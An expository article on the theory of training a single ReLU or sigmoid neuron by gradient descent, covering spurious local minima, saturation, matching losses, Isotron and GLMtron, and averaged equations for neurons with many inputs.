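# Training a Single ReLU or Sigmoid Neuron by Gradient Descent, and What It Says About Larger Networks

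## What it means to train a single neuron

An artificial neuron is a mathematical function that loosely resembles a nerve cell. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A neural network consists of many neurons, with the outputs of some serving as inputs to others. Engineers train almost all neural networks with some version of gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on example data.

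Gradient descent has no general guarantee of success on neural networks, yet it works even on very large ones, and theorists only partly understand why. Since the late 1980s, some of them have studied the smallest case, a single neuron, where the whole problem can be written in one line of algebra. They have proved that gradient descent finds the right weights under some conditions and built examples in which it fails. These results don't necessarily hold for whole networks.

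### The neuron and its activation function

Write the inputs as x = (x₁, …, x_d) and the weights as w = (w₁, …, w_d). The neuron, or unit, computes

σ(w·x + b),

where w·x is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the number b is an optional bias, and σ is the activation function. The bias shifts the point at which the activation starts to rise. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, treat it as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. Many papers leave it out, and the formulas below do too.

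The earliest neurons used a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 as the weighted sum z crosses zero. Kunc and Kléma (2024), in *Three Decades of Activations*, explain why it fell out of use: its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent gets no information from it. Sigmoids are smooth, S-shaped versions of the step. The best known is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 and has slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, is the same curve stretched and shifted to run from −1 to 1. Physicists often prefer the error function, erf(z), the integral of (2/√π)e^(−t²) from 0 to z, because it makes averages over Gaussian inputs easy to compute. All sigmoids saturate, meaning they flatten out when z is large in either direction. The logistic function's slope, for example, falls from 0.25 at z = 0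 to about 0.00005 at z = 10.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z). It returns positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. It has a kink at zero, where software assigns it a slope between 0 and 1. Large language models now mostly use smoother relatives of the ReLU. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) lists 18 models, all with smooth activations such as GELU and SwiGLU, while the Nemotron-3 architecture uses the square of the ReLU, according to *Training nGPT* (2026). Most of the theory of single neurons concerns the plain ReLU and the sigmoids.

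### Losses and labels

Training needs examples, each an input x with a label y, the output that the neuron should produce. The square loss on one example is ½(σ(w·x) − y)². Its average over the whole distribution of possible inputs is the population loss,

F(w) = E[½(σ(w·x) − y)²],

where E stands for the average. The empirical loss is the same average over a finite training set of n examples. Only the empirical loss is available in practice. Theorists often analyse the population loss first, since it removes the accidents of a particular sample and also smooths the ReLU. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, found that with Gaussian inputs the averaging leaves a single irregular point, at w = 0.

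Much depends on where the labels come from. In the teacher-student set-up, a fixed neuron with weights v, the teacher, generates the labels y = σ(v·x). A second neuron, the student, starts from different weights and trains on them. These labels are called realizable because some choice of the student's weights fits them exactly. Theorists usually still call the labels realizable when the teacher's output includes independent, zero-mean random noise. No student can then reach zero loss, but the teacher's weights still give the lowest loss, which is half the variance of the noise.

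Agnostic labels might depend on the inputs in a way that no neuron can reproduce, so zero loss is the wrong standard of success. In *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) compare the trained neuron's loss with OPT, which they define as the smallest population loss that any single neuron with a weight vector of length at most 1 can reach. A guarantee in the agnostic setting bounds the final loss in terms of OPT.

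### The gradient and the methods that follow it

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Two applications of the chain rule give it for the square loss on one example. Differentiating ½(σ(w·x) − y)² with respect to the output leaves σ(w·x) − y. Differentiating the output with respect to the weights gives σ′(w·x)x, where σ′ is the slope of the activation. Together,

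gradient = (σ(w·x) − y) · σ′(w·x) · x.

The three factors are the error, the slope of the activation at the current weighted sum, and the input. The error and the slope are single numbers, so one example can only move the weight vector forwards or backwards along its input. If either number is zero, the example doesn't change the weights.

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, set out the three standard ways to use this formula:

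- Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly subtracts the gradient of the average loss times a small number η, the step size: w becomes w − η∇F(w). On a training set, ∇F is the average of the single-example gradients.
- One-pass stochastic gradient descent, or one-pass SGD, uses the gradient of one fresh example at each step and never repeats an example. Each step is noisy, but on average it follows the population loss. SGD that cycles through a fixed training set follows the empirical loss instead.
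- Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dw/dt = −∇F(w). No computer runs it exactly. Theorists like it because it turns training into a differential equation, along which the loss can never rise: its rate of change is minus the squared length of the gradient.

### One update in numbers

In this example, the student has weights w = (0.2, 0.4), the teacher has weights v = (1, 1), the input is x = (1, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The student's weighted sum is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 and the teacher's is 3. The table shows one update for a logistic student and teacher, and then for a ReLU pair.

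| | Logistic | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Student's output | 0.731 | 1 |
| Label | 0.953 | 3 |
| Error | −0.222 | −2 |
| Slope | 0.197 | 1 |
| Gradient | (−0.044, −0.087) | (−2, −4) |
| New weights | (0.204, 0.409) | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Loss before | 0.0245 | 2 |
| Loss after | 0.0236 | 0.5 |

The ReLU student moves about 46 times as far as the sigmoid student. Its error is nine times larger because its outputs have no upper limit, and the logistic slope makes the sigmoid student's step another five times smaller. Repeating the update on this one example would take the ReLU student's weights to (0.6, 1.2), which give the correct output of 3 on x = (1, 2) but still differ from the teacher's weights. Only examples that point in other directions can correct the remaining difference.

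The ReLU student, at its new weights (0.4, 0.8), next receives the input (3, −2). Its weighted sum is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so it outputs 0. The teacher's sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the label is 1 and the error is −1. But the slope of the ReLU at −0.4 is zero, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the example doesn't change the weights, even though the output is wrong. The logistic student's gradient on the same input is (−0.209, 0.140), so its weights do change.

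A ReLU neuron therefore trains only on its active inputs, the ones that give it a positive weighted sum. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that once the set of active inputs stops changing, the neuron updates like a linear model trained on those inputs alone. Usually the active inputs move the weights, which changes the active set, but if no input is active, the weights never change again.

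### Minima, saddles and convexity

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be a good one. A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. A global minimum has the lowest loss of all, and a local minimum with a higher loss than that is called spurious. The gradient is also zero at a saddle, but some direction still leads downhill, as with the function x³ at x = 0. A small push can therefore move the weights off a saddle, whereas the slopes around a spurious minimum lead back into it.

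Convex functions have no spurious minima. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a convex function has a local minimum and a lower point elsewhere. Along the straight path from the minimum to that point, the function stays on or below a line that descends from the start. The function therefore takes lower values arbitrarily close to the supposed minimum, which is a contradiction.

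The square loss is convex as a function of the neuron's output. For a linear neuron, one with no activation function, it is also convex in the weights, and with standard Gaussian inputs the population gradient is proportional to w − v and vanishes only at the teacher. A nonlinear activation can destroy this. As a function of the weighted sum z, the loss on one example has the second derivative

σ′(z)² + (σ(z) − y)σ″(z),

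and convexity requires it never to be negative. For a linear neuron σ″ is zero and the condition holds. The logistic curve bends downwards for positive z, so σ″ is negative there, and if the output is above the label the last term can outweigh the square. With a label of 0, for instance, the loss is 0.125 at z = 0, 0.482 at z = 4 and 0.500 at z = 8. The line between the two ends passes through 0.312 at the midpoint, well below the graph.

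With the ReLU, the non-convexity has a slightly different source. Tian notes that the ReLU's output is convex in the weights, and that the problem becomes non-convex only when the square loss is applied. A convex function of a convex function is only guaranteed to be convex if the outer function never decreases, and the square loss decreases as the output rises towards the label.

Two training examples with one-dimensional inputs are enough to produce a spurious minimum. Let the input 1 have the label 1 and the input −1 have the label ½. With a positive weight, the neuron is active only on the input 1, and the best such weight is w = 1, with an average loss of 0.0625. With a negative weight, it is active only on the input −1, and the best such weight is w = −½, with an average loss of 0.25. Between them, at w = 0, the loss is 0.3125. Gradient descent with small steps from any negative weight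 ends at w = −½, where the loss is four times the loss at w = 1.

No ReLU neuron without a bias fits both of those labels. If the second label is changed to 0, w = 1 fits both exactly. The spurious minimum disappears, but gradient descent from a negative weight now slowly approaches w = 0 and stalls there, although any small positive weight would be better. Vardi and colleagues classify the origin as a saddle of this kind, where the loss is not differentiable, when the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0. When the neuron has more than one input, the weight vector can turn around the origin, and the later convergence proofs for ReLU neurons depend on that.

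The number of bad local minima can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (2020) cites this result for a ReLU neuron, and theorists had proved similar results for sigmoid neurons in the 1990s. *Beyond Convexity* (2015) shows that even when the labels are realizable, so that some choice of weights fits them exactly, the square loss of a logistic neuron can fail to be convex or even quasi-convex. Quasi-convexity is a weaker condition, which requires only that the weights with a loss below any given level form a convex set.

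Changing the loss avoids these problems. For labels of 0 and 1, statisticians fit a logistic neuron with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the neuron assigns to the correct label. The slope factor then cancels, the gradient becomes (σ(w·x) − y)x, and, as Ye shows, the loss is convex in the weights. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) similarly uses a convex substitute for the square loss. Much of the research on single neurons still uses the nonconvex square loss, because the aim is to understand gradient descent under the conditions found in a network.

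### Why study one neuron

Yehudai and Shamir argued that anyone who hopes to explain the success of gradient methods on complicated networks should expect "a satisfying explanation for their convergence on single neurons". Other algorithms, such as Isotron, can fit a single neuron under minimal assumptions. But in simple experiments, plain gradient descent worked far more widely than the proofs of the time could explain.

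Frei and colleagues argued that a single neuron already presents two of the usual obstacles to analyzing deep networks, nonconvexity and nonsmoothness (kinks like the one in the ReLU). They therefore hoped their results would be "suggestive of what is possible in more complicated neural network models".

Yehudai and Shamir's argument is the safer of the two. A network with one neuron is still a network, so a general theory of training is wrong if it gives the wrong answer for one neuron. The hope of Frei and colleagues depends on something closer to the inference that a theory which is right about one neuron will also be right about a thousand, and that does not follow.

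The gradient formula shows where extending results from one neuron to larger networks could fail. If the student is a sum of several neurons with weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, the gradient for each neuron still has three factors, but the error is now σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x) + … − y, which includes the output of every other neuron. Changing one neuron's weights therefore changes the gradients of the others. The proofs in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) have to control these interactions, which the paper notes are absent when the student has one neuron. In a network with several layers, a neuron above the first layer takes its inputs from neurons that are also being trained, so its input factor changes too.

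In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (October 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues called the single-neuron case "relatively well-understood" and said a complete account of two neurons was still missing. In their analysis, two student neurons that start with small weights first turn towards the same direction, midway between the two teacher neurons, and only later separate to match one teacher neuron each, a stage that doesn't exist when training a single neuron.

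## Sigmoid neurons and their local minima, 1989 to 1999

Three common beliefs of the 1980s about training networks by gradient descent turned out to be false. Researchers knew that gradient descent could get stuck in networks with hidden neurons, the ones whose outputs feed other neurons, but many assumed that it could not get stuck in networks without them. Such a network is a single neuron, or several that train independently on the same inputs, so this meant assuming that a single sigmoid neuron has no spurious minima. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, called this "folk knowledge" and traced it to an analogy with linear neurons, whose square loss is convex. They also described the other two beliefs, which were about networks in general. One was that few starting points lead to a spurious minimum, and the other was that a network stuck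 in a bad place usually classifies its examples correctly anyway.

### Data that a perceptron can separate

A perceptron is a neuron with a step function as its activation. Its training rule, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, adds an input to the weights when the output was 0 but should have been 1, and subtracts it in the opposite case. If some weights classify every example correctly, the data are linearly separable and the rule finds such weights.

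Gradient descent on a sigmoid neuron may fail to separate data that the perceptron algorithm can separate. Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989), in *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed*, constructed separable data for which the square loss has only one minimum, and the neuron at that minimum misclassifies some examples. They also found a set of four two-dimensional inputs for which the loss has local minima that gradient descent reaches from a large region of starting weights.

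The weights that give a logistic neuron its lowest squared error can misclassify an example, even when other weights classify every example correctly. Suppose the neuron has one input and a bias, and the training set has 100 examples with input 100 and label 0.9, another 100 with input −1 and label 0.1, and one with input 1 and label 0.9. With a weight of 2.2 and no bias, the neuron classifies every example correctly and fits the examples at 1 and −1 almost exactly. But it outputs 1.0 instead of 0.9 for the hundred examples at 100, which gives a total squared error of 1.00. With a weight of 0.0435 and a bias of −2.154, the neuron fits the examples at 100 and −1 exactly but misclassifies the one at 1, because its output there is 0.11, below the threshold of 0.5. The total squared error is then 0.63, which is lower than that of any neuron that classifies every example correctly.

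Spurious minima can occur on separable data because the square loss penalizes an output for being too far on the correct side. Sontag and Sussmann removed this penalty in *Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* (1991), so that an output above 0.9 has zero loss when the label is 0.9. The weight of 2.2 in the example then has zero loss. They proved that the new loss has no spurious minima when the data are separable, and that gradient flow reaches separating weights in finite time from any start. If the data aren't separable, a sigmoid neuron can still have spurious minima under the new loss, although a linear neuron can't.

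### A spurious minimum from 125 binary examples

Earlier examples of spurious minima used real-valued inputs, and one also needed labels strictly between the sigmoid's limiting values. Sontag and Sussmann's 1989 counterexample uses only 1 and −1 for both inputs and labels. It has 125 training examples and a tanh neuron with four weights and a threshold (a bias with its sign reversed), which the proof treats as a fifth weight. In a newsgroup post that March, *BP, local minima, perceptrons*, Sontag (1989) described the counterexample as the smallest binary example he knew of.

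Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of both an input and its label leaves the loss unchanged. This makes it possible to describe the 125 examples as two groups:

- Five different inputs, each with three 1s and two −1s, such as (1, 1, 1, −1, −1). Each appears 15 times with the label 1 and once with the label −1.
- The input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which appears 45 times with the label −1.

For each of the five inputs in the first group, the best output is the average of its 16 labels, (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875. The tanh function has this value at a weighted sum of 1.354. The five inputs are linearly independent, so only the weight vector with every weight equal to 1.354 gives all of them that sum. The first group alone therefore has a single minimum, with a total squared error of 18.75.

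At these weights, the weighted sum for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is 6.77. The output is almost exactly 1 and the label is −1, so the 45 copies add about 180 to the total squared error. But tanh is nearly flat at 6.77, with a slope of about 0.000005, so the copies move the minimum by less than 0.002 in each weight. This local minimum has a total squared error of about 199, which is higher than the 125 obtained with all the weights at zero, where every output is 0.

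Sontag and Sussmann used a general lemma to prove that the minimum remains. Suppose one function has zero gradient at the center of a ball of radius r, and a second derivative of at least C in every direction throughout the ball. Suppose also that another function's gradient has length at most A in the ball. If Cr > 2A, the sum of the two functions has a local minimum inside the ball. Here the first function is the loss on the five inputs and the second is the loss on the 45 copies.

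### Exponentially many minima

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1995), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, used the same idea to produce as many minima as they liked. With a sigmoid, the square loss on one example is bounded and flattens when the weighted sum is large. If one example's loss has a minimum where the others are flat, the total loss also has a minimum there.

Their simplest case has one weight, no bias and two examples, input 10 with label 0.55 and input 0.7 with label 0.25. The second example fits exactly at w = −1.57. There, the neuron's output on the first example is close to 0 and that example's loss is nearly flat, so the total loss has a local minimum, with a squared error of 0.30. The other minimum is near w = 0.013, where the squared error is 0.064.

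Adding an example with a much larger input creates another minimum. A weight very close to zero fits the new example, and at that weight the losses on the old examples are almost the same as at zero. At the old minima, the neuron is saturated on the new example, which adds only a constant to the total loss. Repeating this step gives a neuron with one weight n minima from n examples.

For a neuron with d weights, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth divide the n examples into d groups of ⌊n/d⌋ (n/d rounded down). All the examples in a group have the same single nonzero input, so the total loss is a sum of d functions of one weight each. Each function has at least ⌊n/d⌋ local minima. Choosing one from each function gives a local minimum of the total loss, which therefore has at least ⌊n/d⌋^d of them.

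Auer and colleagues plot a surface with 25 minima from 10 examples in two dimensions. One such surface comes from a logistic neuron with the inputs (1, 0), (10, 0), (100, 0), (1000, 0) and (10000, 0), the same five with the coordinates swapped, and the label 0.7 throughout. Along each axis there are five minima:

| Example that nearly fits | Weight | Squared error along that axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
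| 10 | 0.095 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.0097 | 0.25 |
| 1000 | 0.00097 | 0.20 |
| 10000 | 0.000097 | 0.15 |

At each minimum, the examples with larger inputs have outputs near 1 and those with smaller inputs have outputs near 0.5. The two weights don't affect each other, so there are 5 × 5 = 25 minima, only one of which is global. Their total squared errors range from 0.30 to 0.72. Gradient flow ends at the worst of the 25 whenever both starting weights are above about 0.51.

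The inputs in this example differ greatly in size, and the proof also relies on such differences, although Auer and colleagues also found local minima with inputs of moderate size. The theorem covers every combination of loss and activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. For a neuron with a bias, they proved a similar count of ⌊n/(2d)⌋^d local minima under a symmetry condition that the logistic function and tanh both meet. They left open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima.

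Safran and Shamir (2015), in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*, found that the construction is also fragile to adding neurons. In their version for ReLU neurons, a single neuron is overwhelmingly likely to start in the basin of a poor minimum, but a two-layer network with a number of neurons proportional to log d, on the same data, is overwhelmingly likely to start in a basin that contains a global minimum. For m linearly independent inputs and n neurons, the probability of a bad start is at most m(3/4)ⁿ. With 1,000 inputs and 50 neurons, that is less than 0.06%. The result describes the shape of the loss and doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches the bottom of the basin, but it is an early sign that a difficulty with one neuron can disappear when there are more.

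### Labels that the neuron can fit

These multiple minima all depend on labels that no single neuron can fit. Auer and colleagues also proved that when the labels are realizable, a sigmoid neuron's loss has no spurious minima, whatever the input distribution.

The proof follows a straight line. Let w₀ be weights that fit every label and w₁ any other weights, and move from w₀ to w₁ along

w(α) = w₀ + α(w₁ − w₀), with α going from 0 to 1.

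As the weights move in a straight line from w₀ to w₁, the weighted sum on an example x starts at w₀·x, where the output equals the label. It changes at the constant rate (w₁ − w₀)·x, so it either stays the same or moves in one direction. Because the activation is increasing, the output either stays at the label or keeps moving away from it, and the loss on that example can't fall. This holds for every example, so the total loss can't fall either.

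Now suppose that w₁ has a positive loss. Then at least one output differs from its label. If the activation is strictly increasing, like the logistic function, the loss on that example rises all the way from w₀ to w₁. The total loss falls all the way from w₁ back to w₀, so w₁ is not a local minimum.

This is weaker than convexity. The argument only covers lines through a perfect solution. Along a line between two other points, the loss can rise and then fall, so it may not be quasi-convex even with realizable labels. The loss can also have plateaus if the activation has flat parts. A ReLU neuron that no input activates is on a plateau, and gradient descent can't move it even though the loss never rises along a straight line to the solution.

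The activation has to be monotonic. Otherwise the output could move away from the label and come back, and *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) notes that the loss may then have many bad local minima.

### Saturation

Even without spurious minima, gradient descent can be extremely slow, because the square-loss gradient contains the sigmoid's slope as a factor, and that slope is almost zero when the neuron is saturated. A neuron whose output is near the wrong end of its range therefore learns much more slowly than one whose output is near the middle.

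Take a logistic neuron with one weight, no bias, and a single example with input 1 and label 0. If the weight starts at 10, the output is 0.99995, nearly as wrong as possible. But the slope there is about 0.000045, so with a step size of 0.1 the first update lowers the weight by only 0.0000045. Gradient descent needs about 220,000 steps to bring the weight to zero, where the output is 0.5. With the log loss, whose gradient has no slope factor, it needs about 110 steps.

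Auer and colleagues showed that the square loss flattens in this way for any bounded activation with finitely many maxima and minima. Their exponential count of local minima also depended on saturation, because the minima could coexist only if each example's loss was flat near the minima of the other examples' losses.

### A loss that matches the activation

The log loss avoids both problems for the logistic function. Auer and colleagues, and Helmbold, Kivinen and Warmuth in *Worst-case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, described how to construct a "matching loss" with the same advantages for any increasing, differentiable activation φ.

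The construction starts from the gradient. Without the slope factor, the gradient on one example would be (φ(w·x) − y)x. This means that the derivative of the loss with respect to the weighted sum z should be φ(z) − y. Integrating from the point where the output equals the label gives

L(y, φ(z)) = ∫ (φ(s) − y) ds, from s = φ⁻¹(y) to s = z.

The loss is zero when the output is correct and positive otherwise. On a graph of φ, the loss is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at height y. If φ is the identity, this area is a triangle and the loss is the square loss, ½(z − y)².

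To check that the loss is convex in the weights, differentiate the gradient once more. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

H = φ′(w·x) x xᵀ,

and for any vector v,

vᵀHv = φ′(w·x)(v·x)².

Neither factor on the right can be negative, so H is positive semidefinite. The Hessian for a whole training set is a sum of such matrices, so it is also positive semidefinite. The total loss is therefore convex, whether or not any neuron fits the labels.

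For the logistic function, the integral of σ(s) − y is ln(1 + eˢ) − ys. Writing ŷ for the output σ(z), we have z = ln(ŷ/(1 − ŷ)) and ln(1 + eᶻ) = −ln(1 − ŷ). At the upper limit, the integral is therefore

−y ln ŷ − (1 − y) ln(1 − ŷ).

This is the cross-entropy, another name for the log loss when the labels are 0 and 1. Evaluating at the lower limit subtracts the same expression with ŷ replaced by y. That term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect training.

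When no neuron fits the labels, however, the weights that minimize the matching loss generally differ from those that minimize the square loss. This matters for the later guarantees with arbitrary labels. Helmbold and colleagues note that no bounded activation has the square loss as its matching loss.

### Gradient descent and exponentiated gradient

With a convex loss, Helmbold and colleagues could prove bounds that hold for any sequence of examples, even one an adversary chooses. The neuron predicts each label before it is revealed, incurs the matching loss and then updates its weights. The bounds compare the neuron's total loss with that of any fixed weight vector u, including the best one in hindsight.

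For gradient descent with a suitable step size, they proved

total loss ≤ 2 × (loss of u) + 2Z(‖u‖₂X₂)².

Here Z is the maximum slope of the activation (¼ for the logistic function), ‖u‖₂ is the length of u, and X₂ is an upper bound on the length of the inputs.

They also studied exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each weight by e^(−ηg), where g is the gradient for that weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A version called EG± allows negative weights by including a copy of each input with its sign reversed. Its bound is

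total loss ≤ (4/3) × (loss of u) + (16/3)Z(UX∞)² ln(2d),

where U is an upper limit on the sum of the absolute weights in u, and X∞ is an upper limit on the absolute value of any single input component.

The number of inputs d appears only inside a logarithm in the second bound, so EG± does better when most inputs are irrelevant. Suppose a logistic neuron has 10,000 inputs, each 1 or −1, and three of them, with weights of 1 or −1, determine the labels exactly. The bound is 15,000 for gradient descent and about 119 for EG±. The advantage reverses if each of the 10,000 weights is 1 or −1 and each example has a single nonzero input, equal to 1. The bound is then 5,000 for gradient descent and more than a billion for EG±.

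These figures are upper limits, and experiments with artificial data suggested that the true losses are often well below them. But the experiments confirmed that EG± is much better when only a few weights matter. Helmbold and colleagues thought it unlikely that the bounds would extend to networks with several layers, but hoped the comparison between the two algorithms would.

### Random data

The constructions with many minima use carefully chosen inputs and labels. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016) studied the same square loss on random data. In their model, each label is 1 with probability σ(v·x) and 0 otherwise, so a teacher neuron gives the average label for each input, but no student can fit the individual labels exactly.

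They assume that the activation has a positive slope everywhere and that its first three derivatives exist and are bounded. The inputs must have mean zero, vary in every direction and rarely take extreme values (technically, they must be sub-Gaussian). The search is confined to a ball of radius r around the origin, and the teacher's weight vector must be no longer than r/3. Mei and colleagues proved that if the number of examples is at least a constant times d log d, then with high probability:

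- the empirical loss has exactly one local minimum in the ball;
- gradient descent with a small fixed step approaches it exponentially fast from any start within 2r/3 of the teacher;
- the distance from that minimum to the teacher is at most a constant times √(d log n / n).

The first half of the proof concerns the population loss. Moving directly away from the teacher, the loss changes at a rate proportional to the average of

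(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w − v)·x.

The first and last factors always have the same sign because σ is increasing, and the slope is positive, so the average is positive everywhere except at the teacher. This is essentially the straight-line argument of Auer and colleagues, with an average over random inputs instead of a sum over examples.

The second half extends this result to a finite sample. Throughout the ball, the gradient and Hessian of the empirical loss differ from those of the population loss by at most about √(d log n / n). Far from the teacher, the population gradient is too large for this difference to cancel it. Close to the teacher, the population loss curves upwards in every direction, and the empirical loss does too once n is large enough, so it can have only one minimum.

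Auer and colleagues can choose 1,000 examples with 10 inputs each that produce 100¹⁰ minima, and adding examples allows even more minima, but when the data are random and the labels come from a teacher, adding examples eventually leaves just one. The constants in the theorem depend on r, partly because a sigmoid can be nearly flat in a large ball, so the theorem bounds the effects of saturation but doesn't eliminate them. It doesn't cover the ReLU, which isn't smooth or strictly increasing.

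### Isotron and GLMtron

Another option is to keep the square loss as the measure of success but leave the slope out of the update. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, did this with an algorithm called GLMtron. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats

w becomes w + (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − u(w·xᵢ)) xᵢ,

where m is the number of examples and u is the activation. This is gradient descent on the matching loss with a step size of 1. With a step function for u, it is the perceptron rule applied to all the examples at once.

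The proof tracks the squared distance to the teacher's weights v. Kakade and colleagues assume that the inputs have length at most 1 and that u never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. Without noise in the labels, one update reduces the squared distance by

(2/m) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)(v·xᵢ − w·xᵢ) − ‖(1/m) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)xᵢ‖²,

where ŷᵢ = u(w·xᵢ). Because u never decreases, the two differences in the first sum have the same sign. Because its slope is at most 1, the difference between the weighted sums is at least as large as the difference between the outputs. The first term is therefore at least twice the average squared error. The second is at most the average squared error, since no input is longer than 1. So each update reduces the squared distance by at least the current average squared error.

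The squared distance starts at ‖v‖² and can't go below zero, so the errors of all the rounds add up to at most ‖v‖². After T rounds, at least one round had an error of ‖v‖²/T or less. Noise in the labels adds a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√m, regardless of the number of inputs. A good round can be found by measuring the error on a separate set of test examples.

Kalai and Sastry's earlier Isotron algorithm, from *The Isotron Algorithm*, doesn't need to be given the activation. In each round, it finds the nondecreasing function of the current weighted sums that best fits the labels, then uses that function in place of u to update the weights. If the labels have no noise, the teacher's weight vector has length at most 1, and the true activation has slope at most G, then each round's average squared error, summed over all rounds, is at most G².

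With noisy labels, Kalai and Sastry's guarantee holds only if the algorithm gets new examples in every round. Kakade and colleagues removed that requirement with L-Isotron, a version that also limits the slope of the fitted function. On artificial data with 400 inputs and 600 examples, L-Isotron's squared error was 0.34 times the variance of the labels, compared with 0.53 for Isotron, which had overfitted the noise. On five real datasets, GLMtron was about as accurate as linear and logistic regression except on wine quality, where its error was 0.81 times the variance and theirs was 0.73.

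The GLMtron argument for noiseless data also works for a ReLU, because it never uses the slope at the current weights. In GLMtron, inactive examples with positive labels still change the weights, unlike in ordinary gradient descent. A convergence proof for gradient descent on a ReLU neuron therefore has to show that enough useful examples stay active during training.

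## Averaged equations for a neuron with very many inputs, from 1995

In the mid-1990s, physicists found a way to calculate the whole course of training for a neuron with very many inputs, including how long gradient descent takes to reach a minimum, which the locations of the minima alone don't show. *Learning by On-Line Gradient Descent* (Biehl and Schwarze, 1995) introduced the method, and *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla) extended it to networks with any number of hidden neurons. The method describes a neuron with d weights by two numbers, much as a physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without knowing where each molecule is.

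### Two numbers instead of d weights

A student with weights w learns from a teacher whose weight vector v has length 1. Training is one-pass SGD, and each input has d components drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is about d, so the step size is η/d. One update then changes the student's weighted sum on that input by an amount that doesn't grow with d.

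The two numbers, which physicists call order parameters, are the overlap R = w·v and the squared length Q = w·w. The squared distance between student and teacher is Q − 2R + 1, so the student matches the teacher when R = Q = 1.

The student's error on an input depends only on the two weighted sums, s = w·x and t = v·x. With Gaussian inputs, s and t are Gaussian, with variances Q and 1 and covariance R. The average loss therefore depends only on R and Q. If the input components are independent but not Gaussian, the central limit theorem gives nearly the same result when d is large.

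One update changes w to w + (η/d)δx, where

δ = σ′(s)(σ(t) − σ(s)).

Taking the inner product with v shows that R changes by (η/d)δt. Expanding the new squared length shows that Q changes by (2η/d)δs + (η²/d²)δ²‖x‖². The last term is close to (η²/d)δ² because ‖x‖² is close to d.

Each of these changes has an average part and a random part, both of order 1/d. Over d examples, the average parts add up to something of order 1. The random parts partly cancel and add up to only about √d × 1/d = 1/√d, which is 0.001 for a million inputs. If α is the number of examples divided by d, then in the limit of large d the two numbers follow the differential equations

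dR/dα = η E[δt],

dQ/dα = 2η E[δs] + η² E[δ²].

Both right-hand sides depend only on R and Q, so nothing else is needed to predict the course of training.

Later work made the argument rigorous. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) uses a bound that Veiga and colleagues proved in 2022 for smooth, bounded activations. For one neuron, the gap between the true overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most e^(Cηα)√(η/d), where C is a constant. The gap vanishes as d grows if α stays fixed, but the exponential factor makes the bound useless for the very long runs that some activations need. Arnaboldi and colleagues also point out that when η is small, the equations hold in any dimension. Two neurons with the same starting values of R and Q then follow the same curve, even if one has five inputs and the other has fifty.

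Researchers use "mean-field" for two different limits, which have different equations. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) calls the method in this section "dynamical mean-field theory"; here the number of inputs goes to infinity and the number of neurons stays fixed. Arnaboldi and colleagues, like most computer scientists, use "mean-field" for networks with infinitely many neurons. From here on, "mean-field limit" always means infinitely many neurons.

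### The equations for an error-function neuron

Biehl, Schwarze, Saad and Solla all worked with the sigmoid g(z) = erf(z/√2), for which every average in the equations has a closed formula. The reason is that g is itself a Gaussian average. If n is a standard Gaussian number, the average sign of s + n, counting signs as 1 and −1, is exactly g(s). The average of g(s)g(t) over all inputs is therefore the average product of the signs of two Gaussian numbers, s + n and t + n′, whose correlation is R/√(2(1 + Q)). For a correlation ρ, that average is (2/π) arcsin ρ. Applying this to each term of the square loss gives

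F = (1/π)[arcsin(Q/(1 + Q)) + π/6 − 2 arcsin(R/√(2(1 + Q)))].

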